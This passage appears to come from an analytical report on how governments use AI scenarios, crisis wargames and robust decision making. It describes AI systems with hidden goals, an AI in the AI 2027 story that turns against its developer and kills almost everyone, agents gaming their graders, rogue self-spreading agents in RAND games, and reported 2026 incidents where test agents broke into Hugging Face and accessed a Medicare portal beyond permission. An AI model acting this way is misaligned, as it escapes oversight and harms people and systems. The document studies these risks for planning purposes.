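A single judgement can rule out many scenarios. The team decided that the US and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up research, which excluded 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. But governments might race because they fear a rival is about to reach that point. The team also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone else while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This is right if the leader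 is American, but if the leader is Chinese, both conditions can be true, at least on a literal reading, so the rule excludes a scenario that many governments would want to consider.

Britain's Government Office for Science used a similar method in 2023, when it developed a set of AI scenarios with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties and two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. For the update, the office worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, and rewrote all five scenarios.

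| World | AI in 2030 | Work and growth | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Job losses in a few sectors, minimal growth | A fall in AI share prices drags on the economy |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Considerable job losses, modest growth | Criminals exploit powerful models that anyone can download |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | Many new jobs and an economic boom | Countries cannot easily check that others follow safety standards |
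| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs | Most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

No single decision prompted the set. The office wants all departments to use it as a common starting point and to add the detail they need for their own fields. The set gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies in each scenario.

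The office generally assumes that more capable AI will also be more widely used. It acknowledges that law, regulation or distrust could keep very capable AI out of many workplaces, but none of its five scenarios describes that outcome. A labour ministry should write that scenario itself, because a large retraining programme might be least necessary there.

Sets like these also go out of date quickly. The first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025. Three months before publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that changed many people's view of the American lead. The Centre for Future Generations was still drafting its scenarios then and added a new ending to the one called Take-off.

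In Canada, the exercise was a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They met to explore what advanced AI could mean for national security, and no particular decision depended on the result.

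The organisers used three variables: how fast AI improves (five levels), whether people can control it (two levels), and how many developers are at the forefront (three levels). They selected five scenarios from the 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they favoured extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five scenarios feature superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030.

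The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The scenarios cannot be evidence for that, since the organisers chose them partly to draw attention to it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, without relying on the scenarios, that even a 5 per cent chance of such AI within five years would justify having plans, because so much is at stake.

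For AI below human level, the organisers wrote only scenarios in which people can mostly control the systems, because control seemed more feasible at that level. The scenario for advanced but sub-human AI mentions accidents and some loss of control. But after the Hugging Face break-in, a government repeating the exercise would have reason to add a separate scenario in which such AI is poorly controlled.

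### How the choice of scenarios decides the answer

In the mid-2000s the US government based its emergency planning on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Officials used them to decide which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

This is selection bias, and it can arise even if nobody states a probability. A planner might rank equipment by the number of scenarios in which it would help. A bomb-disposal robot that is useful in half of the terrorism scenarios scores six. Rescue boats score one if the set contains a single flood, however often the country floods. The planner has given terrorism 80 per cent of the weight, though she may believe she has treated all scenarios equally.

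Sampling every combination reduces the problem because anyone can see which questions the writers chose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the problem. They picked the four kinds of threat themselves, and where several scenarios fitted one combination, they took the more severe. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers, repeats an earlier view that scenarios are "always selective and political".

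AI scenario writers know each other. The panel that advised the Centre for Future Generations included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, a researcher from Convergence Analysis, and two *AI 2027* writers. It had no members with direct ties to industry, to keep the work independent of commercial interests. Exchanging advice probably improved the drafts, but it makes agreement between scenario sets weaker evidence than it looks.

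A claim that something happens "in every scenario" deserves particular suspicion. The title of the Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* rests partly on such a claim. The centre found significant change in all the scenarios it examined, but its own team chose them. Its better argument, that today's AI could already change a great deal as more people adopt it, would be just as strong without the scenarios.

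### One detailed story

Some writers produce a history, with dates, of one possible future instead of covering a range. They begin with today, write what they expect in the next few months, treat it as having happened, and continue from there. If the story stops making sense, they go back and change an earlier step. This method requires forecasts of the main trends and a view of how companies and governments would respond.

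*AI 2027* is the best-known story of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI is better at programming than any person. In September the company finds signs that a newer version is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year, and that AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that it can control.

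*AI 2027* was written to describe the arrival of superintelligence concretely enough for people to argue about it, not to advise on a particular decision. The project offered prizes for rival scenarios. It also aimed for accuracy, so *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, unlike the British scenarios.

Because the story has dates, people can check it. Its authors estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and by July 2026 their estimate was nearer 75 per cent. If progress kept to one of these rates from the date of publication, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late at 65 per cent and about eight months late at 75. That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, even allowing for self-grading. But it mostly tests how fast AI is improving. It provides little evidence about whether AI systems will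 acquire hidden goals or how governments would react, and the two endings depend on those.

Critics have attacked the dates in AI 2027. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind them and found that one version of its growth curve reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of the starting figures. The team corrected some errors and replied that the dates had also rested on judgement. Later that year they replaced the model with one that gave later dates. They also explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later, which is a fair distinction but one that the title obscures.

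Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI can change the world so fast. They argue that it will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. The AI Futures Project replied that people in fields such as medicine were already using AI without waiting for their institutions. Neither point bears much on *AI 2027*, because its crucial steps happen inside one company. The story depends more on whether shortages of computing power or data would hold back automated research, which remains an open question.

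There is also a problem with any long story. Suppose that it has ten steps and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. Even if each step had a 90 per cent chance, the whole story would have only a 35 per cent chance. The figures must assume that the earlier steps occurred, because one step often makes the next more likely. An AI that can program better than anyone, for example, makes automated research easier to achieve. Extra detail can make a story feel more convincing, as psychologists have found, but every uncertain detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true.

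The probability of the ending can be higher than 11 per cent, because events could reach it in other ways. If the ending had a 30 per cent chance whenever events departed from the story, its total probability would be 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.3, or about 37.5 per cent. Critics who multiply the steps together have shown that the exact story is unlikely, but not that superintelligence or an AI takeover is.

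An unlikely story can still be useful because writing it requires putting events in order. A short scenario can include a line such as "governments respond", but a story with dates has to specify which official learns what, in which month, and how long she has to act. In *AI 2027*, a small committee makes the most important decision after months of secret progress. Officials who read this can ask whether their government would know about such progress and whether it has the legal power to intervene. These questions are worthwhile even if the company, the year and most of the details are wrong. Organisers of tabletop exercises have used the story for the same reason.

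### What a writer needs to know about causes

Abdelwahed and colleagues had to spell out details that human writers can leave vague so that a computer could write scenarios. Their program needs a list of actors, what each one wants, the events that can happen, what must be true before each event, and what each event changes. In their simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, the producers can keep up an embargo only while they act together, so the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits and the embargo continues.

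The researchers tested the program on relations between six countries as of January 2021, with at most five events per story. The program put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a forecast, because the researchers published it in 2026 and could have known about the wars when they wrote the rules. In a second test, on shipping, the program's stories included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

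Writers can meet these requirements for some questions about AI. For a ban on chip exports, they can find out who could impose it, under which law, and which data centres would run short of chips. The requirements are much harder to meet for superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that people might understand its thoughts no better than an insect understands ours. If that is right, no writer can say what such an AI would want or what it would need before it could act.

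When writers don't know the causes, they tend to set each uncertainty to "high" or "low" and describe the result. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, suggest that the stall in their Canadian "AI Stall" scenario could come from a global catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack. Yet the scenario describes falling prices, rising productivity and healthy government revenues, which would be strange after a catastrophe, and the only obstacles in its assumptions are unnamed technical ones. They call the scenario an unrealistic thought experiment meant to mark the lower limit. It serves that purpose, but an official could not use it to judge whether a stall was coming or how long it would last.

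The British set does better with its two slow scenarios, where AI ends up with almost the same abilities for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A government deciding whether to stockpile computing power needs to know which situation it faces, because a stockpile would be valuable in a supply crisis but would do little to overcome a shortage of data.

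A stated cause also lets readers check a scenario as time passes. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, AI companies run out of good data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest, and progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. But in September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability was still rising at close to its usual rate, so the scenario is behind schedule. Before rejecting it, readers can check whether developers are still finding new data, whether agents can do tasks they weren't trained on, and whether investors are still paying for larger data centres.

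## How crisis simulations are run and what they have found

In a tabletop exercise, officials respond to a single simulated crisis instead of reading about several possible futures. RAND has run a long series of these exercises on AI and published its method and findings.

### One game, from briefing to report

RAND calls these exercises "Day After" games. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an information warfare exercise about a fictional conflict between Iran and the United States, which the institute ran six times between January and June 1995. RAND had already used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons. The current series runs on a platform called Infinite Potential and deals with AGI and the systems that might come before it.

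Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises, not ahead of them. The government can still work out beforehand what it would need in a crisis, which is why RAND chose games.

Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In most versions they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player speaks for the interests of a post, such as Treasury secretary, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise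 much as they are today.

One of the scenarios is "Cyber Surprise", which RAND ran six times in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes the plot. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the players on LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that can write software and fix vulnerabilities in it. As the system comes into use, American intelligence starts to lose access to Chinese networks it has been able to enter for years. After the players question the expert, the facilitator leads them through their aims, the options drawn up by their fictional staffs, and the likely consequences. They must agree on what to recommend to the president, such as whether to use the remaining access while it lasts.

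The second turn covers the following week. Cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan's networks fail just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The attacker might be the Chinese state, an AI that its operators no longer control, or someone else exploiting the confusion. The players make a second recommendation, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done before it began.

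Throughout the exercise, a notetaker records the questions on which the players' decisions depend, the capabilities they wish they had, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance) that they want. The notes also cover needs that the players only imply. For example, if the player representing the Treasury asked whether the banks could run on backup systems and nobody knew, the notetaker could record a missing capability that no one had requested. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from every run of the scenario and publish what recurs in an after-action report.

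In Cyber Surprise, many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting what access was left, and some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Players also felt they were guessing, because they had no reliable intelligence on LING MAO or even on how advanced comparable American models were. They repeatedly said that governments should write plans for protecting infrastructure and coordinating with allies before such a crisis.

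The first of these findings depends heavily on the script. The designers told the players that an advantage was about to expire, which gave them an obvious reason to use it. The game shows that such an event would put pressure on a real committee, but not that a real president would give in to it. RAND is studying the same question with a separate game about attacks on a rival's AI industry, and its *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses.

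The note-taking method also affects the findings. Players who hear about a disaster and discuss what they lack will name something, and they can name more without giving anything up. A notetaker with headings for missing capabilities and missing plans is unlikely to report that existing arrangements were good enough. The resulting lists record what worried the players but don't show what a government should buy first.

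### What recurs across RAND's games

Girven, a member of the RAND team, gave an early count of 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now refers to "hundreds" of simulations on its web page.

Some of the reports draw on the same games. RAND's 2026 report on loss of control and its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) each cover 26 games, and both include games from the Business and Civil Society scenario. RAND's report on Europe may also share games with the loss of control report. The other reports are RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) and a report on biological threats by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*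 (2026).

| Subject of the report | Games | Dates of the games | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two on energy in Europe and Korea |
| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any game held in Europe or set there |
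| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
| Biological threats | 10 | Not stated | Viral Uplift |

The Robot Insurgency game shows in the most detail how players respond to a loss of control. In its first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the government learns that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through networks around the world.

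The players' first problem was that the best responses to different attackers ruled each other out. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise forces to head off a move against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's urgent help to shut down the networks through which it was spreading. They therefore wanted a way to trace AI agents quickly to their source. They also looked for robust options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The government could begin on some of these before a crisis.

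In all four runs, players wanted to be able to switch off vulnerable systems selectively. They doubted the government could do so, because private companies make and operate the equipment and some of those companies are abroad. Players in two runs also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

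The economic games dealt with a slower crisis. In nearly every one, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment insurance could respond. They added that a government funded by income tax would lose revenue just as more people needed its help. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. Nobody found a good answer to whether to slow adoption at home while China pressed ahead. RAND's recommendations include faster labour-market data and emergency spending that the legislature authorises in advance.

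In Societal Warfare, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without clear channels to federal agencies. In Viral Uplift, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

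Players in these games repeatedly can't tell who is responsible, and they have to rely on AI companies to tell them what a system can do. The report on economic effects recommends that government build its own capacity to evaluate advanced AI, and players in other scenarios asked for much the same. One institution designed all these games, so their agreement is not strong evidence that government needs this capacity. But the need is easy to confirm without a game, by checking whether the government employs people who can evaluate advanced AI.

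A government that already accepts this recommendation would learn little from another game that repeats it. It could learn more from the exercises that Smith and colleagues at RAND propose, which would either rerun Robot Insurgency with players who already have a tool for tracing attacks or ask players to criticise a finished playbook. If the players with the tool do no better, the government has some evidence against paying for it.

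### Other ways to run a game

The games most similar to RAND's American ones are three for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a national cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

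In the first turn, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has subsidized the company that makes FlowGPT, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, which has few safeguards and which anyone can download and run. The government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company. This design is clever because it shows the players whether their first plan depended on that option.

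The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that they needed to agree on thresholds beforehand. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so the officials could not decide what to protect first. They also depended on the developer's own account of the risks, which might be biased. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers.

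In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, teams play governments and AI companies over several turns, and each team's choices change what the others face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw races between teams destabilise the game world. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

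This design can show things that a two-turn crisis can't, such as how an early decision to race limits later options. The lessons are the impressions of people who know the game very well, and they are useful for teaching. But the designers decided how teams could compete and what happened when they did, so the races went badly partly because of the rules.

The AI Futures Project has its own game, in which players act as political leaders, company executives and AI systems. The project says that about 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*. If players in later exercises based on that story find it plausible, this is partly because earlier players helped to write it. Having a person play the AI makes the exercise more engaging and forces the group to consider what an AI might be hiding, but that person is still inventing what the AI does.

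In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a more practical exercise, in which more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry worked through a security incident involving an AI system. They represented their own organisations, so they could say what their employers would do and who would have to approve it. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a playbook in January 2025, with contributions from OpenAI and other companies. It sets out what information companies can share with the agency about an AI security incident, whom to contact, and what the agency will do with the information. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook can't compel a company to report an incident.

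CISA's exercise addressed a modest question and produced a document that people could use the next day. RAND's games cover a larger subject and usually produce recommendations for others to carry out. Timing explains this difference as much as quality does. In 2024 CISA had a playbook to write, and the companies could see what a present-day incident would involve. Players in Robot Insurgency also asked for rules of engagement for a rogue AI, but no one has yet been given the job of writing them.

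AI companies have taken part in exercises that others organised, but they don't appear to have published results from any crisis exercise of their own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for regular safety drills. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a company has practised shutting down its own agents or calling a foreign government, or what went wrong if it did.

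### What a player can be a witness to

Suppose an official from a health ministry plays the health minister in a game and says that no one in her department could take a hospital network offline. This is evidence about the real world because she knows her department, and a lawyer could check it afterwards. If she then says that China would use the confusion to attack Taiwan, she is guessing, and the game doesn't make her guess more reliable.

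This explains why such exercises are good at exposing missing authority, contacts and information. The participants already have the relevant facts between them but seldom compare them. An exercise can't show what an AI system or a rival state would do, because nobody present knows. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the designers wrote the rogue agents' behaviour, so the players couldn't discover anything about it.

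The value of a game also depends on who plays. Current and former US government staff filled 17 of the 50 player places across the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. The mix varied between runs: in one, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all 11 had worked in government. An analyst may have good ideas about how to respond to a cyberattack but can't confirm from experience that the Commerce Department lacks the power to order a shutdown. On that kind of question, the European sessions with senior officials are better evidence than most of the American ones, even though there were only three of them.

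RAND chose its players sensibly for its purposes, starting with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then adding agencies that AGI might affect and people recommended by those it had invited. But people recruited this way are more likely than their colleagues to take AGI seriously. A committee in a real emergency would include some members who didn't believe the briefing, and persuading them might take up most of the meeting.

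Players' existing beliefs can also decide the result. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built AGI already and asks for government support. Players who were most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who were more worried about the safety of AGI preferred to seek an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant giving up some of the American lead.

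The game's useful result is that the choice depended largely on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. That question is a critical uncertainty for this decision, and although the game could not answer it, analysts can study it before anyone has to choose. The majority recommendation in such a game is not a reliable finding, because different participants could reverse it.

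Some published findings claim more than a game can show. The Societal Warfare report says players found that hostile narratives succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the narratives were convincing. The players were former officials, law students, academics and researchers acting as the president's advisers. No member of the public heard a hostile narrative, so the game could only record what the players believed about the public. Their explanation may well be true, and research on persuasion could test it.

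Repeating a game helps with some of these problems. Players in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they were relying on to coordinate their response. An organiser who had stopped after one run would probably have missed this important objection. However, the runs weren't a controlled experiment, because RAND adjusted the scenario and the options between them as it learned what sharpened the discussion. These changes improved the game but made it harder to compare the groups.

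The process of turning notes into findings also needs some scrutiny. For the report on economic effects, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the games, and people then reviewed the result. This is a reasonable way to handle 26 sets of notes, but summaries tend to leave out points that only one person raised, and a lone objection may be the most valuable thing said in a game. Publishing anonymised notes alongside the reports would let others look for such objections.

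### The games beside the incidents of 2026

The Robot Insurgency games took place in the spring of 2025, and their crisis was set in late 2025 or early 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the imagined attack, but the designers deserve credit for having officials think about AI agents that attack without orders. They chose the subject because experts already discussed loss of control as a serious risk, so they didn't have to predict such attacks themselves.

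According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident and coverage in Fortune, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

Players in the games had anticipated much of this. They said that governments would have trouble attributing an attack by AI agents, and they asked for a way to identify an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also recognised that the government would need information from the companies whose networks had been affected. But in their scenario, attribution was difficult because nobody controlled the agents. At Hugging Face, the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running a test and did not connect them to the attack for a week after it ended. Better monitoring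 at OpenAI would have helped more than a better government tracing tool.

The games produced fewer findings about responsibility. The European officials discussed how hard it would be to act against a developer their government had backed, but Smith and colleagues record no discussion of who should compensate the victims or whether a developer is liable for what its agents do during a test. That is understandable in a two-hour emergency meeting, but someone has to settle these questions afterwards. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

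The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least a month later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, another 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on whom OpenAI thought it had to tell and how soon.

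The European games came closest to anticipating the second delay. Their players found that in a crisis they would know only what the developer chose to share, and RAND published that conclusion on 1 July, more than two months before OpenAI told Canberra. The proposed remedy fits the Australian case less well, because the game involved a company that the players' government had funded, which gave the officials some leverage. A government has much less leverage when the agent in its systems belongs to a foreign developer with which it has no contract. CISA's playbook wouldn't have solved this problem, since it describes voluntary sharing with an American agency.

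The games could hardly have revealed either delay, because in a Day After game players are briefed on the event at the start. They may not know who was responsible, but they never have to discover that something has happened. In the Medicare case, the government's main problem was that nobody briefed it for weeks.

Designers also start with large-scale harm, such as deaths, blackouts or a wave of attacks, because a committee of cabinet members wouldn't meet for less. Access to one government portal would not have reached most thresholds for a national crisis, including the kind the European officials wanted to agree on. A government that prepared only for emergencies could have excellent plans and still not require companies to report the portal incident. The Hugging Face breach was more dramatic, but it too began as a problem for two companies' security teams.

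Most of these scenarios also emphasise a different source of trouble from the real one. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise that CSIS held for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the lawmakers considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. An exercise with a foreign attacker gives lawmakers little practice in dealing with an American company that has lost track of its own test, though China is a serious concern and CSIS itself cited the Hugging Face breach as a sign of what was coming.

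The games can easily get too much credit for what they got right, because Smith and colleagues list 19 items (seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks), and almost any incident would match one of them. A stricter test would be whether the players ranked the relevant gap near the top. Attribution passes this test because it was the central problem in every run of Robot Insurgency. The list doesn't include a duty to notify foreign governments, although the players did want diplomatic channels for responding together once a crisis had begun.

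A government may need a simulation to work out which incidents companies should report, even if it already knows that it wants to hear when an AI agent has been inside its systems. Agents that use the internet could produce many minor intrusions and false alarms. An organiser could give the same 20 invented incident logs to a company's security staff and to officials from two countries, and ask each group which ones it would report, to whom and by when. The reporting rule would have to cover any log that the officials want to see but the company would not report.

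## How scenarios are used to compare policies and set triggers

After using scenario sets and crisis games, officials must choose among many possible responses to several possible futures. The textbook method is to give each future a probability and pick the policy with the best average result. This method fails when experts can't agree on the probabilities, as they usually can't with AI.

### Choosing without agreed odds

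Robust decision making lets planners choose without that agreement. They list their options, score each one in every scenario, and look for one that rarely does badly. They then search for the conditions under which it fails, and either repair it or knowingly accept the risk. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out an early version at RAND in 2003, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the distant future would bring.

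*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as the usual analysis run backwards. Analysts start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. Normally they predict first and then recommend the best response, so people who disagree about the future argue over the prediction and never get to the plan.

Suppose a government wants to prepare for serious accidents involving AI agents. It can wait, pay for a standing response team, or require a licence for every advanced model. Its planners have written three scenarios and estimated the loss from each policy in each scenario, which is the policy's cost plus the damage it fails to prevent. The numbers below are invented and could be in billions of euros, with regrets in brackets.

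| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, no serious incident | Fast progress, serious incident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (5) | 100 (75) | 75 |
| Standing response team | 5 (5) | 5 (0) | 40 (15) | 15 |
| Full licensing | 30 (30) | 20 (15) | 25 (0) | 30 |

Regret is the loss beyond that of the best option in the same scenario:

regret = loss from the chosen option − loss from the best option in that scenario

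If there is a serious incident, for example, licensing is the best policy and loses 25. A government that had waited would lose 100, so its regret would be 75. The response team is the best policy in only one scenario, but its regret never exceeds 15. Under what economists call the minimax regret rule, a government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to rank climate policies when researchers disagree about which model of the climate and economy is right.

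A more cautious official might look only at the worst loss under each policy. She would choose licensing, which never loses more than 30, while the team can lose 40. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), this worst-case rule is often too conservative. In the example, licensing would lose 15 less than the team if an incident happened, but 25 more if progress were slow and 15 more if progress were fast but safe.

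The planners can also check how much the disputed probabilities matter. Let p be the probability of the scenario with a serious incident, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two. The expected losses are then

waiting: 5(1 − p) + 100p = 5 + 95p

team: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p

licensing: 25(1 − p) + 25p = 25

The team has the lowest expected loss when p, the chance of an incident, is above 0 and below 20/35, or about 57 per cent. An official who puts that chance at 5 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore both vote for the team. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them put the chance above 57 per cent.

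The equal split is also an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If progress were sure to be slow whenever there was no incident, waiting would be best for p below about 8 per cent, and the team from there up to 62.5 per cent. If progress were sure to be fast, the team would be best up to 50 per cent. So for any p between 8 and 50 per cent, the team is best however the planners divide the remaining probability between slow and fast progress.

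The estimated losses are open to challenge. Suppose the government can't hire good engineers on civil service pay, and the team limits the damage from an incident to 60 instead of 40. The team's largest regret rises to 35, which is higher than licensing's, and its expected loss is lowest only while p is below about 36 per cent. Robust decision making is meant to find failure conditions like this one. The officials can then investigate whether such a team could do its job. A tabletop exercise could help with part of that, for instance by showing whether the team would have the legal power to disconnect anything.

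Regret also has the weakness of depending on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a moratorium on advanced AI, which nobody on the committee wants and which would lose 60 in either scenario without an incident and 5 in the scenario with one. The smallest possible loss in the incident scenario falls from 25 to 5, so the team's largest regret rises from 15 to 35, while that of licensing stays at 30. The rule now selects licensing, although nothing about licensing or the team has changed. A lobbyist who wanted licences could exploit this by proposing a moratorium. The calculation with probabilities is a useful safeguard, because the team still has the lowest expected loss for the same range of p as before.

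### A water plan with a built-in review

RAND has used the method on real decisions. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California, wrote a plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND used a computer model to test the plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases.

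The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan would probably be fine.

The number of expensive cases fell from about 120 to about 30 if the agency kept its near-term plans unchanged but compared projected supply with projected demand every five years and acted when the gap passed a preset size. The agency chose to do this and also to recycle more water and store more in wet years, which brought the number down to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from ratepayers who were doubtful about climate change. Those ratepayers could agree that the agency should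 act if rainfall fell short without believing that it would.

In the other example, the method changed the answer to a political question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the result depended mostly on two, including how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured victims. The two agencies had assumed no compensation, but at almost any other level, RAND found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed the guarantee.

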